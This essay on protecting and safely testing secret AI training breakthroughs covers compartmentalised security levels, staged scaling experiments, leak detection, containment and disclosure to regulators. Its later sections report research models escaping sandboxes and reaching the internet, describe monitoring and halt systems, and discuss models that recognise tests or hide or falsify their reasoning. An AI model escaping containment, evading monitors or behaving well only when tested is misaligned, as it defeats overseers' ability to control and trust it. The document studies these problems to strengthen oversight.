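**ISL5** confines all work on the most sensitive insights to isolated buildings, with no remote work. Staff need government clearance or an equivalent, may have to live on site, and work on only one part of the project. Different parts buy their equipment from different suppliers. The rules allow no exceptions, even if a critical system is down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are less confident in ISL5 than in the lower levels. They say the lower levels are likely to stop the attackers they are designed for, but only that one could plausibly claim the same for ISL5.

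### Compartments in a small team

Compartmentalisation means dividing secret work into parts and letting each person see only the parts they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for guarding insights. Their example is a data researcher who needs to know something about another group's secret training recipe. In a hypothetical team of eight, three people are developing a new training method, three choose the data, one runs the chips and one tests the models. One of the data researchers wants to know whether the method works better on code or on prose.

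1. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that 40 people can read. The researcher downloads it to her laptop.
2. At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs the chat, but any employee can still open the recipe. A thief needs only one stolen password.
3. At ISL2 the head of the method group decides what she needs and sends a note saying that the gain is fivefold on code and twofold on prose. Someone who breaks into her account gets the note without the recipe. This barrier depends entirely on people's judgement.
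4. At ISL3 each group has a code name and a list of members, and software blocks everyone else. The note goes through a logged channel. The system raises an alert because the two groups have never exchanged anything before, so a spy who asks for material from many groups will stand out.
5. At ISL4 two members of the method group must approve the note, and her copy carries a hidden mark. The groups use separate encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every computer in the data group still can't read the recipe.
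6. At ISL5 the groups work in separate buildings and she doesn't know who is in the other one. An administrator without access to the technical content passes on her request, a security officer checks the answer, and two people oversee its transfer on a storage device.

The main benefit is that fewer people know the whole method. Suppose each person who knows it has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then 55 per cent with 40 people, 15 per cent with all eight team members, and 6 per cent with only the three in the method group.

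A team this small would struggle to keep its compartments separate. The person who runs the chips can probably read everything on them, and the tester may need to know how the method works to decide what to test. An AI agent that can read both groups' files could also reveal one group's secrets in an answer to the other, so each group needs its own agents with separate access rights.

### What the experts agreed on, and where governments come in

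The experts agreed that insights should be compartmentalized and that the main danger comes from insiders and from spies who work through people. They also agreed on most of what belongs in ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most from intelligence work considered them essential for defending against a state.

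They also argued about measures that would damage productivity and research culture. Most supporters and critics agreed that the threat was real and that the damage would be serious, so they mainly disagreed about how much the secrets were worth.

Companies may be unable to reach the top levels alone. Only a government can grant a security clearance, and the secure buildings at ISL5 follow a standard that American intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material. Building them and getting them accredited can take years. Some ISL4 measures, including shielded rooms and systems for vetting staff, also need an early start.

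Requiring government clearance also affects who can run the search. ISL5 restricts access to people cleared by a single country and rules out routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign staff. A joint international body could not meet that condition as written, and a company that recruits worldwide might have to exclude some of the people who made the discovery.

### The cost of secrecy to safety work

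Critics of strict secrecy can argue that it makes the search more dangerous. Safety researchers who don't know how a method works may not know which failures to look for, and mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed if only a few people can check the work. Secrecy can also make it easier for managers to avoid reporting bad results.

Compartments can hide a dangerous result even from honest researchers. Suppose the approval for a search requires a halt at a tenfold gain. The method group finds a fivefold gain and the data group finds a fourfold one, so neither stops. If the gains multiply, the team already has a twentyfold gain, which is over the limit, and nobody knows it.

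Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept much of this. They expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights, because insights exist in conversations and memories, and protecting them means restricting daily work. They single out the ISL5 rule that limits each person to one compartment, since AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. They leave each organisation to decide which insights justify the loss of productivity.

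Cryptographers have long published their methods so that others can find the flaws. They can do this because the security of a good code depends on a secret key rather than a secret method. A dangerous training method has no separate key, so publishing it for review would give away what needs protecting. The cryptographers' practice is still a good argument for letting more trusted people check the work.

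The team could therefore let two outside examiners see both groups' results, add up the gains and order a halt if needed. Five people would then know the method instead of three, and on the earlier assumption the yearly chance of a leak would rise from 6 to about 10 per cent. That increase seems acceptable in return for having someone who can see the whole project. The protection for staff who report problems, which starts at ISL2, should also cover reports that the team is ignoring a dangerous result.

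### Choosing a level for a find

The team has to choose a security level before the first experiment, because it can't build an isolated facility in the week after a discovery. It should plan for the most dangerous result the search could plausibly produce and relax the rules if it finds something minor.

The security level should match the strongest attacker likely to want the finding. A method that makes training 10 per cent cheaper may need only ISL2. A threefold gain that appears only in the largest runs would interest rival developers and their industrial spies, which points to ISL3. A hundredfold gain that works on cheap hardware would interest every major intelligence service, which points to ISL4 or ISL5. These examples are only illustrative, since a state that wants to help its own companies might spend heavily to steal even the threefold gain.

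The right level of security can depend on the finding. A short idea that works for many kinds of model deserves more protection than a complicated trick that works for one. If dozens of engineers need the method to do their jobs, ISL5 may be impractical. Some ideas become visible as soon as a product uses them. For example, no level of office security would have kept the basic idea of reasoning models secret after the first one went on sale.

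How long the secret would last anyway matters just as much. If outsiders find the method at a rate of *a* per year and it leaks at a rate of *l* per year, it stays secret for 1/(*a*+*l*) years on average. The rates used here are invented, because the RAND framework gives no leak rates for its levels and the estimates in *AI 2040* are for different security designs. Suppose a stricter level cuts *l* from 0.3 to 0.1 per year but halves the speed of the team's defensive work.

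| Outsiders' rate *a* | Years secret, looser level | Years secret, stricter level | Defensive work done under the stricter level, compared with the looser one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | The same |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 41% less |

When outsiders are close behind, the stricter level gives the team only about seven more weeks, and the team loses much of its preparation. The stricter level is more useful when nobody else is near the discovery, provided the extra secrecy doesn't slow the defensive work too much. The team could apply the strictest rules only to the recipe and let people revising thresholds or safety tests work under looser ones, using only the size of the gain.

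### Recognising a leak

Monitoring software may detect warning signs inside the organisation, such as someone opening unfamiliar files or copying material from several compartments into one place. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, lists patterns that companies have alleged in recent disputes, such as employees taking secrets in their last days at a job, hiding the transfer and moving straight to a competitor. Most people who change jobs have done nothing wrong, and none of these checks would catch someone who simply remembers the method.

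A canary trap can help trace a leak. The team gives each recipient a slightly different version of a document and watches for any version to turn up elsewhere. For example, one copy of a recipe might give a setting as 0.03001 and another as 0.03002. The differences must not spoil colleagues' experiments.

*How Should you Protect your Machine Learning Models and IP?* (Warden, 2022) describes a similar trick for finished models. A developer could train an image model to label a particular company's logo "duck", and a stolen copy would probably make the same mistake. This works for stolen weights, but a rival who stole only the training method and used other data would get a model that never learned the mistake.

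Often the only outside sign of a leak is that a rival suddenly achieves the same gain. That gain looks the same whether the rival stole the method or read the same papers, bought more chips and had the same idea. Yavorsky and Shwarts (2025) explain in *Protecting Trade Secrets* that a legal claim depends on how someone discovered a secret, not on the technology itself. Dated records of failed experiments would support a claim of independent discovery, but the rival is unlikely to show them to a competitor.

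The two rates from the previous example give a starting estimate of the chance that a rival's success came from a leak. If the method leaks at a rate of 0.1 a year and outsiders find it independently at 1 a year, the chance is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. If outsiders find it at 0.1 a year, the chance is 50 per cent.

A canary can change that estimate a great deal only if it turns up in the rival's work. Suppose a planted detail survives in one leak out of five and would appear by coincidence in one out of a thousand independent discoveries. Finding it raises the estimate from 9 per cent to 95 per cent. Failing to find it lowers the estimate only to about 7 per cent, because most thieves would have rewritten the recipe or retold it from memory.

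Some cases also fall between theft and independent discovery. A former employee might mention at dinner that a certain approach was a dead end, or that the company had stopped publishing on some topic. A rival's researchers could then do the rest of the work honestly, without knowing they had been helped.

A regulator doesn't need to establish how a second developer got the method before acting, since the developer has it regardless. The searcher does need to check whether someone on its team leaked it, because that person may still be there when the team finds its next result.

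## Studying a candidate model in a restricted environment

A team that keeps its method secret still has to train a candidate model to find out how dangerous the method is. It has to do this in a setting where the model can do little harm if it turns out stronger than expected. The steps below illustrate one way to do this, combining ordinary research practice with safety rules that developers already apply to their largest models.

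### Testing in steps

The UK government's 2023 *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* suggested that companies set risk thresholds before scaling up their models and be ready to pause if the safeguards for a threshold are missing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists similar commitments in companies' own policies, including testing models during training and halting development if worrying abilities appear before suitable safeguards are in place. The same approach could work for a candidate model, starting from a much smaller size. The sizes in this table are only examples.

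| | Reproduce the effect | Fit the trend | Predict the next size | Approve one increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10¹⁷ operations a run | Up to 10¹⁹ a run | No new training | At most ten times the last run |
| Network | None | None | None | Separate cluster with no internet |
| Training data | Public text, screened for weapons and hacking material | The same text | The same text | New topics only with permission |
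| Tools for the model | None | None | None | Simulated computers only |
| Staff | Two or three people who know the method | A tester and an outside examiner join | The approving body sees the forecast | A monitoring team joins, with power to halt the run |
| Measured | Gap in loss between the old and new methods | How the gap changes with size | Expected range for loss and test scores | Loss during the run, dangerous abilities afterwards |
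| Result that stops the work | Gain above the agreed limit, or no effect | Gain growing too fast, or no curve that fits | Pessimistic forecast above the limit | Result outside the forecast, a dangerous ability or a broken monitor |

The team trains the tiny models in pairs, one with the old method and one with the new, using the same text and equal compute. Both methods need careful tuning, because a badly tuned old method can make the new one look better than it is. The team repeats each pair with different random starting values to see how much the losses vary by chance. A run of 10¹⁷ operations takes about 17 minutes on a chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. A model that small can barely write a sentence, so the early restrictions mostly protect the method from theft.

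If the effect doesn't recur, the team normally has nothing left to study, unless someone expects the method to help only at larger sizes. In that case, the approving body should set in advance the largest size the team may test, since "it may still work at the next size" could justify any number of larger runs.

The team has to write down its forecast before the run, or it will be able to explain almost any outcome afterwards. A candidate that beats the forecast may be too strong for the safeguards around it. One that falls short may only have a bug, but the team still can't predict what its method does. The team should find out why the candidate fell short before training anything bigger.

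During the larger runs, the team watches the loss so that it can stop partway if the model is ahead of the forecast. Reinforcement learning and other post-training should need separate permission from pretraining, because they can add as much capability as another tenfold step. The candidate should also do no work apart from the tests. If it helps write the code for its own successor, it is doing research that nobody approved.

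Scaling up in small steps takes little extra compute. If each run is ten times the size of the one before, all the earlier runs together add about 11 per cent to the compute of the last. With threefold steps, they add 50 per cent. The time required is a bigger drawback, because going from 10¹⁹ operations to 10²⁵ takes six tenfold increases. If each round of training, tests and review takes a month, the six rounds take half a year, which could use up much of a head start. Most searches should reach one of their limits well before then.

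### Predicting a large run from small ones

Loss usually falls in a regular way as compute grows. Suppose that with the old method it follows

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05),

where *C* is the number of operations in the run. Cutting the loss by 5 per cent then takes

(1/0.95)^(1/0.05) ≈ 2.8

times as much compute. A new method that lowers the loss by 5 per cent at the same compute therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.8. Differences that look minor on a chart of losses can be worth a great deal of hardware.

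Now suppose that a new method gives exactly the same loss as the old one at a starting size *C*₀, but that its exponent is −0.055. To match a run of size *C* with the new method, the old method needs a run of size *C*′, where

(*C*′/*C*₀)^(−0.05) = (*C*/*C*₀)^(−0.055).

Solving for *C*′ and dividing by *C* gives a gain of (*C*/*C*₀)^0.1. If the starting size is 10¹⁷ operations, the gain grows like this:

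| Operations in the run | Increase from the start | New method's loss, compared with the old | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1 | The same | 1.0 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10 | 1.1% lower | 1.3 |
| 10¹⁹ | 100 | 2.3% lower | 1.6 |
| 10²¹ | 10⁴ | 4.5% lower | 2.5 |
| 10²³ | 10⁶ | 6.7% lower | 4.0 |
| 10²⁵ | 10⁸ | 8.8% lower | 6.3 |

A team that tested only the tiny model would see no effect and miss a method equivalent to using 6.3 times the compute in a run at the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

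However, the forecast is sensitive to small errors in the exponent. If the true exponent were −0.053, the gain at 10²⁵ operations would be 3.0, and if it were −0.057, the gain would be 13. At 10¹⁹ operations, the largest size in the fitting step, either exponent would change the loss by less than 1 per cent from the central forecast, which ordinary variation between runs could hide. The same error matters much less over a shorter extrapolation. At 10²⁰ operations, the two exponents give gains of 1.5 and 2.6. This is the main technical reason to raise the size one step at a time and refit the curve after each step.

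Real curves also flatten out, because no model can predict text perfectly. Suppose half of the starting loss is a floor that no method can remove, and only the other half follows the power law. A 5 per cent drop in the total loss is then a 10 per cent drop in the reducible half, which takes 8.2 times the compute instead of 2.8. A team that ignored the floor would seriously underrate its method.

### An experiment with two model sizes

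Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested whether a few well-known methods work equally well in small and larger models. They call an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at both sizes, and compute-dependent if its gains depend on scale. A compute-dependent advance may even harm performance in small runs.

They began with published results. The original transformer paper, for example, reported that a transformer trained with 3.3×10¹⁸ operations translated as well as an older kind of model trained with 7.7×10¹⁹. From comparisons like this, they estimated a gain of 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few specialised parts of the network for each token. They classed both as compute-dependent.

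They then trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2, one with about 50 million parameters and one with about 110 million, for 50,000 steps each. They used the unmodified model's final loss as the target and counted how many steps each modified model needed to reach it. If a modified model never reached the target, they compared how long it and the unmodified model took to reach the modified model's best loss. Two of the methods change attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others.

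| Method | What it does | Estimate from published results | Gain, 50 million | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Shares stored data between parallel parts of attention | About 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some of the earlier ones | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Arranges the attention calculation to suit the chip's memory | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
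| Layer normalisation | Rescales values inside the network | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Encode word order as rotations | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three together | | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

In the smaller model, sparse attention needed almost twice the compute to do the same job. A team that dropped every idea after a failed first test would have rejected sparse attention, although it can be very useful for long texts. Sanderson and colleagues advise researchers who suspect that a method is compute-dependent to plan larger tests before dismissing it.

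The combined gain from the three methods that worked in the small model fell from 3.5 to 1.8 in a model twice the size. Extrapolating from small tests can therefore overstate a method's value as well as understate it. "Compute-independent" is also too strong a label for a gain that shrinks this much with model size.

The experiment supports the general idea better than it supports the individual numbers. The larger runs used only about 2.2 times the compute of the smaller ones, which is far too narrow a range to fit a trend. The researchers couldn't afford bigger models, and they stopped at 50,000 steps although the full-size GPT-2 version needs about 600,000 to finish learning. They didn't test mixture-of-experts models, better data, reinforcement learning or techniques that give a finished model more time to reason. In the larger model, both attention methods reached a lower loss than the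 unmodified model. Under the paper's definition, their gains should therefore be above 1, but the reported gains are 0.93 and 0.96.

FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of operations, so a limit on operations alone would miss methods that make the same chips run faster. Multiplying the separate gains gives 3.65 and 1.92, which are close to the combined gains. An examiner assessing the combined work of separate research groups should therefore expect their gains to multiply, at least roughly.

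Google, like Magic, already works through sizes in this way for commercial reasons. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, quoted by Sanderson and colleagues, hoped in 2025 that automation would make the process 100 times faster. At that speed, a safety review between sizes would take up most of the schedule, and managers would be tempted to skip it.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has published more than other developers about how it contains models during research, partly because its containment failed. In July 2026 an internal research model got out of its restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

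OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then restored jobs one at a time as each met new security rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its AI development over safety concerns.

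Early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities added to the urgency. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In August, the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller runs and checked the models' behaviour and the safeguards. This is the closest public example of separate approval for a larger training run, though OpenAI was checking its own work.

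The August rules also expanded monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The company estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as running the models it watches. A search team would have to include this in its compute budget from the start.

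Anthropic, by contrast, saw no need that month to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A developer with enough protection in place gains little by stopping. But developers usually judge for themselves whether their protection is enough, and OpenAI, for example, had believed in its own containment until July.

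OpenAI had to pause again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's rules, the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. But staff took about two and a half more hours to stop the job. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added blocks at two independent layers.

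### OpenAI's current rules for research models

On 18 November, OpenAI described its rules for all its frontier models in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The rules are not specific to candidate models that test a new algorithm, but most of them would suit such models. They divide a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass through a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage.

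During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment training alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without live internet access, a change reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). A sandbox limits what each model can use, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and network controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to look for gaps in these barriers. The monitoring system automatically stops the job and calls security staff if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

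Research models need stricter controls than released ones, partly because they haven't finished their safety training. Researchers may also use them in unusually large groups, such as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And during training, models take huge numbers of actions that no one reviews individually.

The halt system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* addresses the September delay. It is a central service, connected to every research job that runs a model, and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If the service goes down, the output also stops.

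The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to act, so a fast switch helps only if the decision is also fast. In September, the stop took hours even though detection took minutes. To avoid this delay, the written approval for a search could require an automatic halt unless a named person gives a reason to continue.

OpenAI has proposed something similar for unanswered alerts as part of its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Engineers use them in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than an aircraft's.

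*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese financial news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's training safety guidelines. A colleague outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

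A written dissent would be useful in an algorithmic search, because everyone who understands the method well enough to criticise it probably also hopes it works. The individual veto would suit a search too, but its holders all work for OpenAI. The company has begun to bring in outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. That arrangement would let outsiders study a candidate model without taking its weights or the method out of the building.

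Before OpenAI's staff can use a model for everyday work, it has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of real programming sessions to see how the new model would behave. Once the model passes, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal systems. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this access as a major change in risk. A candidate model should therefore need the same outside approval for internal use as for release.

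### Training agents in simulated worlds

An older proposal would restrict what an agent knows as well as what it can access. In a 2022 forum post, Jacob Cannell suggested training agents from scratch inside simulated worlds that contain no computers and no information about the real world. Researchers could watch how the agents treat one another and keep the designs that behave well. An agent that had never encountered the idea of software would find it hard to work out that it was running on a computer, and even harder to attack one.

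The proposal fits the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects but not language models, because their training text is full of material about computers, hacking and AI safety tests. A model trained without that material would be much less like the ones people want to understand.

Even for brain-like AI, isolation limits what testers can learn. They can't find out whether an agent that has never heard of biology would help with a biological weapon. An agent that behaves well in a simulated village might stop doing so once it learns what it is and who controls it. The designers might also reveal more than they intend, through errors in the simulated physics or through the words they teach the agent.

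A search team could borrow part of the idea by leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data for early candidates, then adding those subjects back one at a time. That would make the first models safer but could distort the measurements. Magic's gain over DeepSeek's recipe depended heavily on the type of text, so a method that shows a modest gain on screened data might show a much larger one on the subjects the team removed.

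### Abilities that appear only at scale

Testers can't tell from a forecast of loss which tasks a model will be able to do. Many dangerous tasks consist of a long series of steps, all of which have to go right. If a model gets each step right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will complete a 20-step task in fewer than one attempt in 1,000. At 90 per cent per step it will succeed 12 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent of the time. A tester who counts only completed tasks will therefore see almost no success and then a sudden jump, even though the model improves steadily at each step.

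Testers can get an earlier warning by scoring each step of a task separately, provided they know what the steps are. This method fails when a larger model does the task a different way, or when it has a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test. Testers also have to try hard to bring out what a candidate can do, since a low score may only reflect poor instructions or too little time.

The length of a test matters too. If a model takes a harmful action once in 10,000 steps on average, a 100-step test would catch it about 1 per cent of the time, but the model would take that action at least once in about 63 per cent of 10,000-step jobs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a small group of staff used a model built for long tasks, this longer use revealed new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI suspended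 access and used the failures to design new tests.

That experience supports running longer tests inside the restricted environment. It also suggests that these tests have limits, because people discovered the failures only when they used the model for real work. Somebody will eventually have to use a candidate outside the tests or accept that some of its behaviour will remain unknown.

### Models that recognise tests

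Unlike an ordinary workplace, a restricted environment has no live internet, its tasks may look artificial, and its files may name people who don't exist. A capable model may infer that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere, and stricter environments make that inference easier.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites sources familiar with debates at the two companies who say that some of the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning entirely or written a false account of it that would satisfy a human reader. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no measurements, so readers cannot tell how often this happens. Even a low rate would matter for a candidate model, because reading its reasoning is one of the main ways to find out why it did something.

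Good test results are weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model can recognise tests. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, there is 95 per cent confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3 per cent of such situations. But if it recognised 900 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those whatever its real tendencies, only 100 tests remain informative, and the upper limit rises to about 3 per cent. If it recognised every test, the results would provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

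Under OpenAI's guidelines, researchers should track whether models identify tests and change their behaviour, according to 卜. Replaying real work sessions also helps, because the material is genuine. Neither method reliably counts the tests that a model recognised without showing it. The approving body should therefore treat a clean record as weaker evidence when the candidate is more capable. It should also ask whether the safeguards would still hold if the model tried to get around them.

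### Keeping a useful model inside

A candidate that passes its tests may be very useful, and its developers will want to use it. The organisation has already paid for it, and letting staff use it costs little more. Unreleased models have recently proved famous mathematical conjectures, so a team could honestly argue that leaving its candidate in a sealed cluster wastes a chance to help science. If the candidate is good at AI research, it could also help its owner stay ahead of rivals.

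Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. More than two dozen sources told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some insiders think the technical problems can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

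Keeping a model internal prevents criminals from asking it for help and competitors from training their own models on its answers. The company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than hundreds of millions of customers. It can also withdraw the model quickly without breaking anyone else's software. If the candidate was trained with a secret method, internal use gives outsiders fewer chances to guess what the method does.

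An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The incidents of 2026 support that view, since the model that reached Hugging Face's systems was unreleased. An internal model may also have access to more dangerous things than a public one, including the company's own code and the tools for training its successors. If it speeds up the company's research, the company's lead over everyone else grows while outsiders see only its older products. Some employees told Mills that they fear executives will put profits before safety, and that risk applies to internal models too.

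The proposal to stop training avoids these dangers, but it would end most defensive searches, which can't measure a method at large scale without training a model. A narrower rule could allow the training and forbid every use except testing. The approval would list the permitted tests and the date by which the team must delete the weights, and anyone who wanted the candidate for other work would need a new approval from the outside body. The team would lose whatever the model could have contributed to science or to its own research. The rule would also remove one reason to interpret doubtful test results leniently, because a pass would no longer let anyone start using the model.

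## Deciding whom to tell about a dangerous finding

Once a team has tested its candidate model, it knows things that regulators, other developers and perhaps other governments would want to know. If the team tells nobody, existing rules will remain designed for weaker methods, but telling everyone would give the method to people who may misuse it. The team can instead tell a limited group, but it then has to decide whom to include and how much to tell each of them.

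### Four layers of a finding

Suppose a developer finds a method with a 30-fold efficiency gain. It could disclose any of these layers separately:

| Layer | What the developer might tell someone | What the recipient could do | What a rival would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "We have found a large efficiency gain" | Tighten security and review the rules | A reason to search |
| Size | The gain is 30-fold in runs of a stated size | Reset compute thresholds | A way to rule out lesser ideas |
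| What it enables | A small cluster can now train a model that finds unknown software flaws | Prepare defences and test safeguards | A reason to want the method |
| How it works | The training procedure itself | Check the claim fully and look for new kinds of failure | The method |

The developer doesn't have to disclose the layers in this order. It could warn a public health agency that small groups will soon be able to train models that help make pathogens, without mentioning the 30-fold gain or the method.

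### What a regulator needs to know

Suppose a regulator requires safeguards for any model that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train. With the new method, a developer can train an equally capable model with

10²⁶ / 30 ≈ 3.3×10²⁴ operations.

The regulator can lower its threshold to that number knowing only the size of the gain. It does need to know where the developer measured the gain, because a scale-dependent advance is worth more in larger runs. In this example, the gain either stays constant or doubles with each tenfold increase in the size of the run:

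| How the gain behaves | Gain at the new threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30-fold at every size | 30 | 3.3×10²⁴ |
| 30-fold at 10²⁶ operations, less in smaller runs | 14 | 7.3×10²⁴ |
| 30-fold at 10²² operations, more in larger runs | 115 | 8.7×10²³ |

The lowest of these thresholds is about an eighth of the highest, although the developer could truthfully report "a 30-fold gain" in every case. The regulator should therefore ask how the gain changes with scale. It should also ask how large the gain is for the abilities that worry it most, since a method may help more with code than with prose.

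The regulator would need proof as well, because a developer could benefit from lying about the gain. If the developer exaggerated it, the new threshold would cover rivals' harmless models, while understating it might let the developer's own dangerous models escape the rules.

A regulator can test the developer's claim without learning the method. The regulator would train a model with a good published recipe and 3×10²² operations. The developer would then train a model with 10²¹ operations, starting from random weights and using only text that the regulator supplies. Inspectors would count the chips and disconnect them from every network, so that the developer couldn't add compute or copy from a stronger model. If the developer's model predicted a secret test text at least as well as the regulator's, the developer's method would be at least 30 times as compute-efficient as the published recipe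 at that scale. The two runs would cost about $21,000 at 2025 prices.

This test can't detect whether a developer is understating its gain, because the developer could run a weakened version of its method and show only a tenfold gain. To rule that out, an examiner would have to read the code and the records of earlier experiments, so at least one outsider would have to learn the method. A full-scale test would also produce a model as capable as those the threshold is meant to cover, so it would need separate approval.

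### What rivals could infer from the size

Knowing only the size of the gain could help rivals find the breakthrough. If they see 20 equally promising research directions and think there is a 50 per cent chance that exactly one of them contains a breakthrough, a team that fully explores one direction has a 2.5 per cent chance of finding it. News that the breakthrough exists doubles that chance to 5 per cent. If the team also learns that the gain is 30-fold, and can rule out 12 of the directions because they could never produce so much, its chance rises to 12.5 per cent.

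These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why even a number on its own needs protection. Knowing how the gain changes with scale would help rivals more, because only some kinds of idea work equally well at every size. The regulator needs that information but has no reason to publish it.

A change to a public threshold is harder to hide. The regulator could wait for a scheduled review and then cut the limit to 10²⁴ operations, which would cover the 30-fold gain and about a threefold allowance for ordinary progress. Outsiders would see the cut but couldn't tell how much of it came from a single discovery. The old limit would stay in force until the review, though, and the new one would cover some models that don't need the extra safeguards.

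### The possible recipients

A government can do the most with the news. It can change thresholds, monitor smaller clusters of chips and warn the agencies that defend against hacking or disease. It can also keep the method for its military or pass it to a favoured national company. It therefore matters which office is told, because a regulator can change a threshold without knowing the method, while an intelligence agency may want the method most of all.

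Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims, though they can't change the law. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for giving them more information than the public gets. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, including information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

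Evaluators may carry secrets to their next job, and attackers may target them for what they know. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it responded by investing more in security.

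Rival developers who are told about a dangerous finding could check whether their own safety tests and security would be adequate for similar models, but they might also try to reproduce the method. A warning about what the method enables would be enough for most of the safety work, so the finder has little reason to share more unless the rival already has the method.

Two developers can't easily find out whether they have made the same discovery, because asking reveals part of the secret. If both report to the same government office, its staff can notice the match without telling either developer how the other's method works. The staff could then ask both to hold back, and each would find it easier to agree if its rival did the same.

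An international body could inform all its member states at once, and it would need to know only the size of the gain to update a treaty threshold. However, no international body has this job, and a member state told of a breakthrough in confidence might start its own search.

### The "Responsible Reporting" framework

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose a system for sharing safety information among developers, governments and independent experts. Who receives a report depends on its subject:

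| Subject | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training techniques, compute, upcoming training runs, uses of the model | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Test results, accidents, near misses, signs of dangerous abilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Alignment methods, safeguards, security standards, staff screening | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

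After receiving a report, officials would consult specialists, ask the developer for more information and, if necessary, run further tests. They could then recommend new rules. Kolt and colleagues give the example of updated compute thresholds. Other developers would test their own models for the same danger and improve their safeguards.

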